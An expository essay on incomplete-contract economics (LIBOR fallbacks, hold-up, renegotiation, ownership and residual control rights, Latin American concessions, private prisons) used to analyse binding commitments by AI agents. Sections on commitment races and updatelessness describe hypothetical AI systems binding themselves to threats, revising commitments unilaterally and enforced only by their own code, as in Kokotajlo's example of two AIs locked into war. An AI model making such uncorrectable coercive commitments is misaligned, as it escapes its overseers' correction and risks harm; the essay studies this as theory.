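# Incomplete contracts and unforeseen contingencies as a precedent for the binding commitments of AI agents

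## What is an incomplete contract, and how does an AI agent's commitment resemble one?

An incomplete contract is an agreement whose terms adjust less to future events than its parties would like. Economists have formally modeled such contracts since the 1980s, largely to explain why firms own the assets they do and who decides what a contract leaves out. A similar problem arises when an advanced AI agent binds itself to a course of action, or its developers bind it, before anyone has thought of everything that could happen afterwards.

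Loans based on LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, illustrate the contractual problem. LIBOR was meant to reflect what large banks paid to borrow without collateral, and a panel of banks supplied the figures used to calculate it. A floating-rate loan would typically charge LIBOR plus a fixed margin. More than $200 trillion of contracts used the rate, according to the US Federal Reserve's rules for replacing it (Federal Register, 2023). After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, most banks found other ways to borrow short-term, so the panel had few real transactions to report from. Several banks also admitted misconduct over their submissions. The last dollar LIBOR panels stopped after June 30, 2023.

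Many of these contracts did have a clause for a missing LIBOR. But *Bilateral Loans and Hedging the LIBOR to SOFR Transition* explains that the drafters had a technical fault or some other temporary problem in mind, and their remedy was to poll dealers for a rate or reuse the last one available. That works for a day or two. However, if a loan charges LIBOR plus 2 percentage points and the last published LIBOR is 5%, the borrower pays 7% until the loan matures, whatever happens to interest rates. The floating-rate loan has become a fixed-rate loan that neither side chose. In March 2022 Congress set default rules for the contracts that would outlive LIBOR and had no workable replacement rate. Default rules are terms that the law supplies when an agreement is silent.

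### Complete and incomplete contracts

Economists compare real agreements with an ideal, the complete contract. Oliver Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes it as having "everything that can ever happen" written into it, and notes that actual contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, define this ideal mathematically. Let θ be a state, or contingency, meaning one way the world may turn out that affects what the parties should do. Let Θ be the set of all states, and A<sub>θ</sub> the set of actions possible in state θ. A complete contract is a function *f* that assigns to every θ in Θ an action *f*(θ) in A<sub>θ</sub>. The parties agree on *f* ex ante, before they know which state will occur. Ex post, once they know the state, they carry out the action that *f* assigns to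 it.

Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls a contract incomplete if it is not as fully contingent on the state of the world as the parties might like. A lease that sets the same rent in all weather is therefore not incomplete if nobody wanted the rent to depend on the weather. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, similarly calls a simple contract only "apparently incomplete" if it delivers the outcome the parties wanted. Tirole also complains that the literature has no clear definition of the term, and Maskin admits that his own is broad enough to cover some insurance contracts that economists do not normally call incomplete. Maskin's definition is adequate here because it compares what the agreement provides with what the parties wanted.

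The LIBOR loan contracts were incomplete by this definition even though they specified what to do when LIBOR was unavailable. Their drafters had assigned one action to two states, "LIBOR is missing this morning" and "LIBOR is gone for good", when the parties would have wanted a different action for each. An incomplete contract can therefore give a definite instruction that is wrong. For software that executes its instructions without asking anybody, this is probably more worrying than a missing instruction.

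### Why agreements fall short

Maskin finds three main reasons in the literature. The first is that some facts are observable but not verifiable, meaning that the parties can see them but whoever enforces the agreement cannot establish them. In Maskin's own model, a buyer and a seller both know, by the time they trade, what the good is worth to the buyer and what it cost the seller to make. A court knows neither number, so it could not enforce a price that depended directly on them.

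Parties may also fail to foresee an event, or be unable to describe it in advance, perhaps because there are too many possibilities to think through. Even when they have foreseen it, the clause may cost more to write than it is worth. Maskin doesn't deny that this last reason has force, but he sets it aside because economists have no widely accepted way to measure the cost of specifying one more contingency.

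In practice these reasons overlap. From 2019 the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both companies had foreseen the event but had trouble defining what would count. OpenAI's charter described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which a judge could hardly check. Willison (2026) traces the clause's later changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement, according to documents the press reported a year later, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would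 verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause is no longer in force.

The 2023 wording is the most interesting of these for contract theory because the parties, unable to describe the event in physical terms, defined it by the money it would bring. Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem relies on the same idea. It holds that, under stated conditions, being unable to describe future events does not make the parties worse off as long as they can forecast their payoffs.

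### Unlikely, indescribable, never conceived of

In everyday speech, an "unforeseen" event may be one that somebody thought improbable, one that nobody could describe, or one that nobody had thought of. Much of the dispute over whether unforeseen events matter depends on which meaning people have in mind.

An unlikely event is a member of Θ with a low probability. Suppose a clause costs $10,000 to draft and would save the parties $1 million in an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected saving is only $1,000, so they leave the clause out. They chose this gap knowingly and could calculate its expected cost.

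Tirole uses a research contract as his example of an event that nobody can describe in advance but whose payoffs are known. A sponsor pays a research unit to find an innovation. Neither can describe the innovation beforehand, since the research is meant to discover what it looks like. But they can imagine that some number *n* of techniques will be available at the end, and label them 1 to *n*. If the research succeeds, one technique will be worth *V* to the sponsor and the others nothing; if it fails, all of them will be worthless. They can therefore write a contract under which the unit describes a technique when the work is over, and the sponsor either accepts it and pays a fixed share of *V*, or refuses it and pays nothing. With *V* at $10 million and the share at 60%, the sponsor gains $4 million by accepting a technique that works and would lose $6 million by accepting a useless one.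 The sponsor therefore pays only for a technique that works, even though nobody described it in advance, provided that the two cannot renegotiate afterwards. Tirole concludes that such contingencies are not unforeseen.

An event that a party never conceived of is missing from Θ, so it has no label, probability or forecast payoff. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call such a party unaware of the event, as opposed to uncertain about it. They give the example of someone who plays a board game without knowing one of its crucial rules and discovers the rule halfway through. Coming to conceive of a new possibility is called awareness growth, and it differs from ordinary learning, in which a person shifts probability among possibilities they had already conceived of.

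Asking a party for odds can't distinguish these conditions, because the question itself makes the party think of the event. A banker asked in 1995 for the chance that LIBOR would end has then conceived of it. The text of an agreement doesn't settle the matter either. The Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), a group of private firms convened by the Federal Reserve and its New York bank, notes in *FRN Fallback Language* that most LIBOR contracts do not appear to have envisioned a permanent end to the rate. But it also notes that firms were still issuing LIBOR-based products, and the British regulator had already announced that the panel banks had agreed to support LIBOR only through 2021. Some of the people drafting those later contracts must have known that the rate's end was coming.

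Economic models mostly cover events that are unlikely or indescribable. Tirole points out that the modellers assume parties choose their contracts and investments to maximise expected utility, which requires them to know at least how their payoffs depend on those choices. Maskin concedes at the end of his paper that this may be too much to expect of real agents.

### Commitments, policies and updateless agents

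A commitment is an arrangement that makes an agent act later as it said it would, even if it would then prefer not to. People find such arrangements hard to make and usually rely on the law or their reputation. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, suggests that an AI system could "just alter the code" instead.

An agent can benefit from binding itself in advance. The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Macé and colleagues' version, an agent called Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but foresees perfectly how she will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares (drives straight on) and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. If Alice decides on the spot, she swerves once the predictor has dared, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees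 this and dares, so she gets −1. If she has instead bound herself to dare whatever happens, the predictor foresees that daring would cause a crash, so it swerves and Alice gets 0. She gains a point by committing and never has to carry out her threat.

Alice decides in advance on a policy, a rule for what an agent does in each situation it can distinguish. Her policy has one entry for "the predictor swerved" and one for "the predictor dared". It has the same form as Maskin and Tirole's function *f*, except that its inputs are the agent's observations instead of states.

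An updateless agent does this as a general rule, following the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, whatever it has observed since. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by the agent's prior beliefs, which it held before making the observations. In the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on decision theory and AI, insisted that such an agent still learns, in that it responds to news in the way its past self would have wanted.

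The agent also does not have to list its commitments one by one. It is supposed to behave as though it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes this as one "great commitment", with the details to come later. This spares the agent the work of drafting a contract's terms in advance, because it can work out a term when the occasion arises (if it has the computing power). Unlikely events are not a special problem, since the prior gives each of them some weight. But the prior gives no weight to a possibility the agent had never conceived of, and there the policy has the same kind of gap as the LIBOR loans.

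### Why binding early means binding with less awareness

In the game of Chicken, the player who throws out the steering wheel first has the advantage. Kokotajlo argues that agents who choose purely by consequences will therefore race to commit, and that becoming updateless is especially tempting because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. A commitment counts as first if the other side learns about it before settling its own, whichever comes earlier in time.

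A rival may commit while an agent is still thinking, so the race rewards agents for deciding before they have thought of very much. We can calculate the danger in Macé and colleagues' game. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver is a "crazy" type, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. If Alice commits now to always daring, her expected payoff is −10*p*, because she crashes whenever she meets this type. A policy of swerving if the other driver dares gives her −1, so always daring is better only if *p* is below one in ten. If she would put *p* at one in five after thinking about it, always daring gives her −2 and she should not commit to it. But if the crazy type never occurs to her, she reasons as if *p* were zero and commits.

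In Kokotajlo's own, higher-stakes example, two AI systems each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. Each counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what a formula for dividing gains would allow, but their formulas differ slightly. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. This is an argument about idealised agents, and nobody has observed a commitment race of this kind between AI systems. Kokotajlo labels the claims "weakly held". The arithmetic of Chicken is sound, but nobody knows how often real agents will face anything like it. Macé and colleagues propose that once the awareness of an agent in Alice's position has grown, she should switch to the policy she should have adopted at the start. They call this approach open-minded updatelessness.

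### How far the comparison goes

| | Contract | AI agent's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two or more, all of whom agreed | The agent, and sometimes a developer or another agent |
| Terms | A function from states to actions | A policy from observations to actions |
| Enforcer | A court or an arbitrator | The agent's own code, or whoever controls it |
| Gap | A state with no action, or with one the parties would not want | A situation with no action, or with one chosen in ignorance of it |
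| Revision | Renegotiation, by consent of all parties | Often unilateral revision, by the agent alone |

The likeness is weakest in the bottom row. A contract has a counterparty, and changing it presumably takes both sides' consent, as Maskin notes. A borrower cannot escape a loan by announcing that circumstances have changed. But a commitment that an agent imposes on itself may need nobody's consent to change. If Alice can revise hers whenever she likes, she can correct an oversight, but she can also back out when carrying out the threat would hurt her, and a predictor who knows this has no reason to swerve. If she has made revision impossible, she keeps her bargaining power but cannot correct her mistakes.

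She has no court to turn to either. When LIBOR ended, Congress and the Federal Reserve could put a sensible rate into contracts that lacked one. If an agent's commitment is enforced only by its own code, no outside body can fill the gap or excuse the agent from performing, unless somebody builds one.

The arrangements also serve different purposes. The borrower and lender may both prefer a sensible replacement rate to a frozen one, in which case they share an interest in repairing the contract. In Chicken, the normal predictor is better off if Alice reconsiders, and would readily give her reasons to. Results from contract theory that rely on the parties' shared interest in a repair should therefore apply more readily to agreements between AI agents, or between an agent and its developer, than to threats an agent makes on its own.

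## What happens when the parties can rewrite the agreement later?

A borrower and a lender stuck with a frozen LIBOR rate can negotiate a new one. Once the problem has arisen, renegotiating should leave neither side worse off, because either could have insisted on the old terms. Suppose a contract releases a seller from delivering a machine that turns out to be worth $20,000 more to the buyer than to the seller. Sticking to the contract would forgo that $20,000 gain, whereas a sale at any price between the two valuations would benefit both sides.

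The possibility of rewriting a contract causes problems before anyone rewrites it, because people who expect a change act on the terms they expect to end up with. A clause that rewards an investment or punishes a breach has little effect if both parties know they will want to drop it when it would apply.

### Hold-up

Suppose a buyer plans to order a specialised part from a seller. Before anyone has designed the part, the buyer can spend 6 on adapting its factory, which would make the part worth 10 more to the buyer. This is a relationship-specific investment, meaning it pays off mainly if the two keep dealing with each other. No court can check whether the buyer has made the investment, so the contract can't require it or provide payment for it. The investment would give the two parties a combined gain of 10 − 6 = 4.

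The buyer and seller have to settle the price after the design exists. Suppose they then split the gains from trade equally. The buyer would pay the whole 6 but keep only 5 of the extra 10, so it doesn't invest, and the net gain of 4 is lost. Economists call this hold-up, because the seller can use the gap in the agreement to capture part of the return on money the buyer has already sunk. More generally, if the buyer keeps a fraction *b* of a gain *g*, it invests only when the cost is below *bg*, although any cost below *g* would be worth paying. With a gain of 10 split equally, the parties miss every investment that costs between 5 and 10.

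Both parties in this example can do the sum on the first day, and the buyer doesn't invest because of the result. The seller wants the buyer to invest, since it misses out on 5 otherwise. It could offer 2 towards the factory in advance, but the buyer would keep that money whether or not it invested, and would still be comparing a gain of 5 with a cost of 6. The seller could instead promise to take only 3 of the extra 10, which would leave the buyer with a profit of 1. But once the buyer has spent the 6, the seller does better by asking for 5, and a court can't enforce the promise because it can't measure the gains.

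A fixed price would solve the problem if the parties could specify the part today, since the buyer would pay the same whatever it did to its factory and would keep the whole 10. So the hold-up depends on the contract being incomplete. (Ownership of the factory or the tools can also matter, because it affects what each side can do without the other.)

### Procedures for revising the terms

Parties who cannot fix the terms in advance may be able to agree on a procedure for setting them later. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked how far such a mechanism could fill a contract's gaps. The mechanism is a game written into the contract, and the parties' moves determine the outcome. Hart and Moore worked out the best mechanisms for encouraging relationship-specific investments and for sharing risk. They concluded that, in both cases, the parties' ability to rescind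 the contract and negotiate a new one severely limits the revisions a mechanism can make.

The buyer and seller above illustrate the limit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the part is worthless without the investment. Under the contract, once the design exists, each party must tell an arbitrator whether the buyer invested. If both say yes, they trade at a price that gives the seller 3 and the buyer 7. If either says no, they are forbidden to trade. As long as the contract is final, the seller will say yes if the buyer has invested, because 3 is better than nothing. The buyer can count on 7, so it spends the 6.

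Now suppose the parties can rescind the agreement. The seller lies by saying no, and the contract then forbids a trade that both parties know is worth 10. They cancel the prohibition and split the 10 equally, so the lie raises the seller's share from 3 to 5. Because the buyer expects this, it is again comparing 5 with 6 and doesn't invest.

The prohibition fails because it hurts both sides. Both parties can gain by cancelling a punishment that destroys value, so they tend to renegotiate it away. They are less likely to cancel a fine that the seller owes the buyer, since the buyer would be giving up money for nothing in return. But the arbitrator has only two conflicting statements and cannot tell which party to fine.

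The same reasoning applies to Kokotajlo's two AI systems, whose commitments lock them into war. Both would be better off with a truce. If they can negotiate one, they probably will, and then the threat of war deters less than its makers intended. If they can't, the threat keeps its deterrent effect, but the two systems end up fighting.

### How easy should renegotiation be?

Parties might therefore want renegotiation to be costly. Schwartz and Watson (2001), in *The Law and Economics of Costly Contracting*, give an example in which a seller can spend 20 to improve a good. If the seller invests, the good is worth 80 to the buyer with probability ½, 20 with probability ¼ and −20 with probability ¼. Otherwise, it is worth 20 with probability ¾ and −20 with probability ¼. Delivery costs nothing, so the parties should trade whenever the value is positive. Their expected joint gain is ½ × 80 +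 ¼ × 20 − 20 = 25 with the investment and ¾ × 20 = 15 without it.

Under a simple contract, the buyer pays a fixed sum and the seller delivers nothing unless they renegotiate. When the good is worth having, they make a new deal and split its value equally. The seller therefore expects 2.5 on top of the fixed sum if it invests and 7.5 if it doesn't, so it chooses not to invest.

An option contract can do better. The buyer may take the good at a high price, or refuse it and pay a lower price. The contract sets the two prices so that the buyer takes the good only when it is worth 80, and the gap between the prices rewards the seller for making that more likely. But if renegotiation is free, a buyer who values the good at 80 can refuse it, renegotiate and keep half of the 80. The buyer will therefore accept a price gap of at most 40, which is too small to make the seller invest. If renegotiation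 uses up a fifth of the value at stake, the buyer gets only 32 by refusing. The gap can then rise to 48, which is just enough to make the seller invest.

| Share of the surplus lost in renegotiation | Does the seller invest? | Joint payoff under the option contract |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 15 |
| One fifth | Yes | 24 |
| All of it | Yes | 20 |

These payoffs leave out the cost of writing the contract. In the bottom row, the parties waste the good whenever it is worth 20 because renegotiating costs too much. So they want renegotiation to be somewhat costly, but not prohibitively so. For more elaborate contracts that rely on reports from both sides, Schwartz and Watson find that the parties want renegotiation to be as costly as possible. AI agents that could strike a new deal in milliseconds would be close to the top row, where easy renegotiation hurts them.

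Human parties can't simply forbid themselves to renegotiate. Courts give more weight to the parties' latest expression of intent than to earlier ones, and Schwartz and Watson report that the law treats a clause against renegotiation as unenforceable. They think parties should be free to choose such a clause. A court could enforce it by restoring the payments in the original contract whenever one party asked. Someone who had agreed to worse terms in a renegotiation could complete the trade on those terms and then sue for the original payments. The other side would foresee this and have no reason to trust the new deal.

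### Choosing not to know

Parties can also avoid a renegotiation by not collecting the information that would prompt it. *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) considers a manager who agrees to do a task for a firm's owner. The manager can save effort by buying equipment and then hiring staff. The saving depends on how easy the task is to delegate, which only the manager learns, and only after signing.

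The manager is risk-averse and would like insurance in the form of better terms if delegation turns out to be hard. But a manager who finds delegation easy could then claim that it was hard. To discourage this, the contract offers the better terms only if the manager hires fewer staff than would be efficient. This condition hurts a manager who finds delegation easy more than one who finds it hard, so it makes the false claim less attractive.

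Now suppose the owner also sees the equipment purchase, which comes before the hiring. If the manager buys different amounts depending on how easy delegation is, the purchase reveals how easy it is. The limit on hiring is then only wasteful, so the owner and manager agree to lift it. A manager considering a lie can expect this, so the limit no longer discourages lying. To avoid this, the parties could have the manager buy the same equipment in either case, which has its own costs, or they could keep the owner from seeing the purchase. Dewatripont and Maskin prove that keeping the owner uninformed can be the better choice if delegation varies enough in difficulty and labour is sufficiently cheap relative to capital.

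If the parties could commit not to renegotiate, extra information would never hurt them, because the contract could ignore it. When they can renegotiate, ignorance can help only if it lasts, and an owner who could inspect the equipment later would be tempted to. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that it may be enough not to send an inspector at the start, since some investments, such as intangible capital, are hard to measure afterwards. They also cite a related result that a creditor who observes less of what an entrepreneur does can more credibly threaten not to refinance a bad project, which discourages people with poor projects from applying for loans.

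Their result complicates the usual explanations for incomplete contracts. Parties may leave some contingencies out of a contract even if they foresee all of them and could describe and monitor each one at no cost.

### Infrastructure concessions in Latin America

Real contracts do get rewritten, often quickly. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) covers more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. A concession gives a private firm the right to run a service such as a toll road or a water system for a fixed period, commonly 15 to 30 years. The firm usually has to invest in assets that it cannot take away or use for anything else. Guasch counted only significant changes that the contract had not provided for, so scheduled tariff reviews do not count as renegotiations. Guasch, Benitez and colleagues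 updated the figures in *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* (2014), where PPP stands for public-private partnership.

| | Renegotiated, 1985–2000 | Average time to renegotiation | Renegotiated, 2014 update | Average time to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 30% (41.5% without telecommunications) | 2.2 years | 68% | 1.0 year |
| Transport | 55% | 3.1 years | 78% | 0.9 years |
| Water | 74% | 1.6 years | 87% | 0.8 years |

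In the original data, operators requested 61% of the renegotiations, governments requested 26%, and both requested the rest. The outcomes also tended to favor operators. Tariffs rose in 62% of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19%, and the operator's investment targets were postponed in 69%.

Some of these changes were probably sensible. Operators often borrowed in dollars and collected their revenue in local currency, so the devaluations in Mexico in 1994 and Brazil in 1999 could disrupt a reasonable contract. But Guasch thinks there were too many renegotiations for this to explain them all. A firm can win an auction by offering a tariff too low to cover its costs, then ask for a higher one once it has no competitors. In that case the auction selects the firm best at renegotiating. Consistent with this, 60% of the concessions awarded for the lowest tariff were renegotiated, compared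 with 11% of those awarded for the highest fee paid to the government.

The speed of renegotiation supports the same conclusion, since a bidder can plan to renegotiate in the second year, while a currency crisis would happen then only by chance. However, the data stop in 2000, when many of the concessions were still young, so late renegotiations are underrepresented and the average of 2.2 years is probably too low. Guasch also found that, outside telecommunications, 46% of the concessions awarded by competitive bidding were renegotiated, but only 8% of those awarded by direct negotiation. Guasch attributes this to firms getting better terms at the outset when they negotiate directly, which leaves them less to ask for later. But more than three quarters of the directly negotiated contracts were in energy, and less than 10% of electricity contracts were renegotiated overall, so part of the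 difference may come from the sector rather than the method of award.

Governments hold up investors too. Once the pipes are in the ground, a mayor facing re-election may refuse a tariff increase that the contract promised. Guasch reports that this kind of risk can add 2 to 6 percentage points to a project's cost of capital, and that a 5-point increase requires tariffs about 20% higher. Investors who foresee the hold-up either charge for it or stay away, much as the buyer in the example did.

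A government could refuse an operator's request and let the operator abandon the concession. That would hurt both sides, because the government would have to find another operator and might get no better offer. Guasch and colleagues found that governments seldom do this. Only about 5% of the region's partnership contracts were cancelled, and operators know how reluctant governments are. Peru, Chile, Colombia and Mexico have since changed their laws, and the new rules include a freeze on renegotiation for at least the first three years. Schwartz and Watson say private parties cannot write bans of this kind for themselves.

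### Highway contracts in California

Renegotiation can be expensive even when neither side is trying to exploit the other. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimated the cost for highway paving in California. The state's transport department, Caltrans, publishes a list of the materials and tasks a job needs, with an estimated quantity for each. Contractors bid a price per unit, and the lowest total normally wins. The actual quantities always differ somewhat from the estimates, and sometimes the ground under the road proves unstable and needs extra work, so the two sides then negotiate over payment. Collin's *Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions* uses the article's data for 1999–2005 to calculate that the final payment exceeded the winning bid by about $190,000 on average, or 5.8% of the engineers' estimate.

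Much of that money paid for real work, so it does not measure the cost of changing the contract. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007), an earlier version of the study, explains how the economists inferred that cost from the bids. If contractors expect an extra dollar of profit from later changes, competition should make them bid a dollar less. In 414 contracts from 1999 and 2000, however, an extra dollar of payment for certain kinds of change was associated with bids about $2 higher. The contractors apparently expected those changes to cost them more than they brought in, through disrupted work and disputes, and raised their bids to Caltrans to cover the loss, which they could do without knowing exactly what would change.

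The 2014 article estimates these adaptation costs at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, much more than the contractors' markups. On a bid of $3.2 million, the average in the earlier sample, that is roughly $240,000 to $450,000. Difficult roads need more changes and also cost more to pave, which could raise bids for a different reason, so the economists controlled for Caltrans's own estimate of each project's cost. They also used the part of the variation in extra payments that depends on which Caltrans engineer supervised the job, since engineers have some discretion over those payments. The estimated adaptation costs remained large. They include disruption to the work as well as bargaining, so faster or friendlier negotiation would remove only part of them.

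## Who decides what the agreement leaves open?

In a renegotiation, each side compares the offer with what will happen if the talks fail. If the contract doesn't settle that, somebody has to decide it. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells out and a second print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't mention one. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, think it obvious that the decision belongs to whoever owns the printing press. The printer can refuse the job and hold out for a better price if he owns the press, but if the publisher owns it, the publisher can order the extra copies.

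Grossman and Hart divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract does not settle. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. The owner may use the asset in any way that they have not signed away and that the government has not taken from them. If many rights might matter, each in different circumstances, listing them all costs too much, and it may be cheaper for one party to buy all the rights except those the contract lists.

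Hart recalls that he and Grossman were trying to explain why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. They first thought the answer was authority, since an employer can tell an employee what to do. But a contract can also give a buyer authority over a seller, for example by letting the buyer choose how many widgets to order at prices agreed beforehand. Owning the other firm differs from contracting with it only when something comes up that the contract doesn't cover.

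Residual rights cover whatever the contract does not specify, so they extend to events that its drafters never conceived of and could not have written a clause for. The owner of the press, for example, can decide about a second print run even if no one had imagined that the book would sell.

### The power plant and the coal mine

Hart's main illustration is a power plant built beside a coal mine to burn its coal. The plant and the mine have separate owners, who sign a long-term contract on the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the contract can't deal with each of them. Ten years later the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal costs less to mine but more to burn, and the mine's owner may be within her rights to supply it.

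The plant's owner can offer to pay for low-ash coal, but the mine's owner can charge a great deal for the change because bringing coal from another mine would be very expensive. This is the hold-up problem again, and Hart traces it to one residual right, that of deciding which coal to dig. The plant's owner could have expected this sort of trouble without thinking of ash. He might then have built the plant at an equal distance from several mines, accepting higher transport costs to avoid depending on any one of them.

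He could also buy the mine. He would then be able to order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refused to supply it, so he could safely build next door. But the mine's former owner, who would now manage it for him, would have less reason to look for ways to run it more efficiently. When she owned the mine, she could act on such an idea and keep the benefit. As an employee, she would need his permission, and he could demand a share of the gain in return.

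Grossman and Hart argue that nobody could write an enforceable promise binding the mine's new owner to intervene only when there was a clear joint gain. Residual rights are by definition the powers that the parties were unable to specify in advance, and a promise to use them only in the right cases would have to specify those powers. If such a promise were possible, a merger could never do any harm, because the new owner could keep the old coal price, pay the manager the whole profit of the mine, and interfere only when it helped.

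A more modest remedy is to give the plant's owner one specific right, such as choosing which part of the mine the coal comes from. Grossman and Hart agree that this would be sensible if only one right were at stake, but they have in mind a business with many aspects, any of which might become the important one.

Buying the mine also achieves little if only its current manager can run it. That manager could demand a huge raise for switching to low-ash coal, and would have much the same hold over the plant as before. Grossman and Hart give the example of a client who buys a one-lawyer firm. The client may be no better able to get a special service out of the lawyer than if the firm had stayed independent. Grossman and Hart use "control" to mean control over things, which gives control over people only to the extent that those people need the things and can be replaced.

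### How ownership affects investment

Grossman and Hart assume that when the parties bargain, each gets its outside option, meaning what it would have if they made no deal, plus half of whatever a deal adds. Write *J* for the joint value of a deal, and *v*<sub>B</sub> and *v*<sub>S</sub> for the outside options of a buyer and a seller. The buyer receives

*v*<sub>B</sub> + ½(*J* − *v*<sub>B</sub> − *v*<sub>S</sub>) = ½*J* + ½*v*<sub>B</sub> − ½*v*<sub>S</sub>.

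So each party's return on an investment is half the rise in joint value plus half the rise in its own outside option. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, describes an investor who thinks partly about the deal and partly about starting the bargaining from a good position. A planner would give the outside options no weight, because the parties reach a deal and never use them.

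In the earlier example of the specialised part, the buyer could spend 6 to add 10 to the joint value, but declined because it would keep only 5. Suppose now that the seller can also invest, spending 3 to add 5, and that production needs an asset, such as a set of tools. If the buyer owns the tools, its investment raises its outside option by 6, because it could take the tools and have the part made elsewhere. If the seller owns them, its investment raises its outside option by 3. Investing does not improve the outside option of a party without the tools.

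| Who controls the tools | Buyer's return on spending 6 | Seller's return on spending 3 | Who invests | Net joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 | Buyer | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Seller | ½ × 10 = 5 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4 | Seller | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Both, each with a veto | 5 | 2.5 | Neither | 0 |

If both invested, the net gain would be 6, but no way of assigning the tools achieves this. Strengthening one party's incentive to invest weakens the other's, since they can't both walk away with the same tools. The best they can do is to let the buyer own them. On these numbers the seller would agree to that even without being paid. When the seller owns the tools, each party ends up with a net gain of 1; when the buyer owns them, each ends up with 2. (This ignores anything the tools are worth apart from the two investments.)

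When there is more than one asset, two firms that each keep their own assets may both invest a moderate amount. Moore takes this to be the usual case, and reads the theory as an argument for markets as much as an explanation of firms. He also concludes from it that assets that depend on each other should have the same owner, and that unrelated assets should have different owners.

These conclusions depend on the bargaining rule. Moore credits David de Meza and Ben Lockwood with showing that the predictions can change radically under a different one. Suppose the parties split the joint value equally unless one of them could do better by leaving, in which case that party gets just enough to stay. A buyer who owns the tools and invests alone now gets 6, because it could get 6 by leaving and half the joint value of 10 is only 5. It has spent 6, so it only breaks even and has no reason to invest.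 Grossman and Hart had expected their results to hold for many other ways of dividing the gains.

Bargaining power can also come from the contract itself. Hart points out that a contract could give the plant's owner the right to make a final offer, which the mine's owner can only accept or reject. He would offer a little more than the cost of mining low-ash coal, she would accept, and he could safely build next door without buying the mine. But if she then found a way to cut the cost from, say, $50 a ton to $40, his offer would fall by $10 and the saving would earn her nothing extra from him. Owning the mine might still help her, because she could sell the cheaper coal to somebody else. Hart admits that a cleverer contract could, in theory, reward her discovery directly. He knows of few contracts that assign bargaining power by giving one side the final offer, which he finds awkward for a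 theory in which the parties are fully rational.

### Who owns an insurance agent's clients?

Grossman and Hart apply their theory to the American insurance industry, where the asset is the list of policyholders. Some companies own the list, so an agent who leaves cannot take the clients along. Other companies sell through independent agents, who own their lists and can move a client to a competitor.

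Whether the company or the agent owns the client list, the other has less reason to invest in keeping clients. Agents earn part of their commission when clients renew. If the company owns the list, it can raise its prices or let its service decline, and the agent loses renewals they worked to secure. If the agent owns the list, the company has less reason to spend money on finding and keeping clients whom the agent can take elsewhere. Grossman and Hart therefore expect agents to own the list where renewals depend heavily on the agents' work.

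The figures they collected are consistent with this. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance, which clients renew often and where good handling of a claim may decide whether they stay. In life insurance the share was about 12%. Within life insurance, about 46% of agents said they frequently placed term policies, which last a few years and then need renewing, with companies that leave the list to the agent, compared with 19% for whole-life policies.

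This is fairly good evidence for a theory that is hard to test, but none of the figures measure anyone's effort. Grossman and Hart also had to argue against a competing explanation, in which companies tie agents to themselves so that other insurers can't profit from the companies' advertising.

### Private prisons

An owner may use residual rights to do something that the contract allows but the other party dislikes. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny studied this problem in private prisons in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). American governments write elaborate contracts with prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care, work and education. According to Hart, these contracts are still significantly incomplete on the guards' use of force and the quality of the staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards who may not know how to respond to violence.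 Its position is like that of the mine's owner who supplies high-ash coal.

In the model, the government can pay the company to hire better guards whenever the harm exceeds the saving, but the company still puts too much effort into finding ways to cut costs. Suppose it costs the company 1 to work out how to run the prison with cheaper staff. The change would save it 5 and do 4.5 worth of harm to the prisoners and the public. Once the plan exists, using it yields a joint gain of 0.5, so the government and the company have nothing to gain by renegotiating. After subtracting the cost of developing the plan, everyone together is worse off by 0.5, but the company makes a profit of 4. A warden employed by the government would have needed permission to make the change and could have expected little of the saving, so he probably would not have developed the plan.

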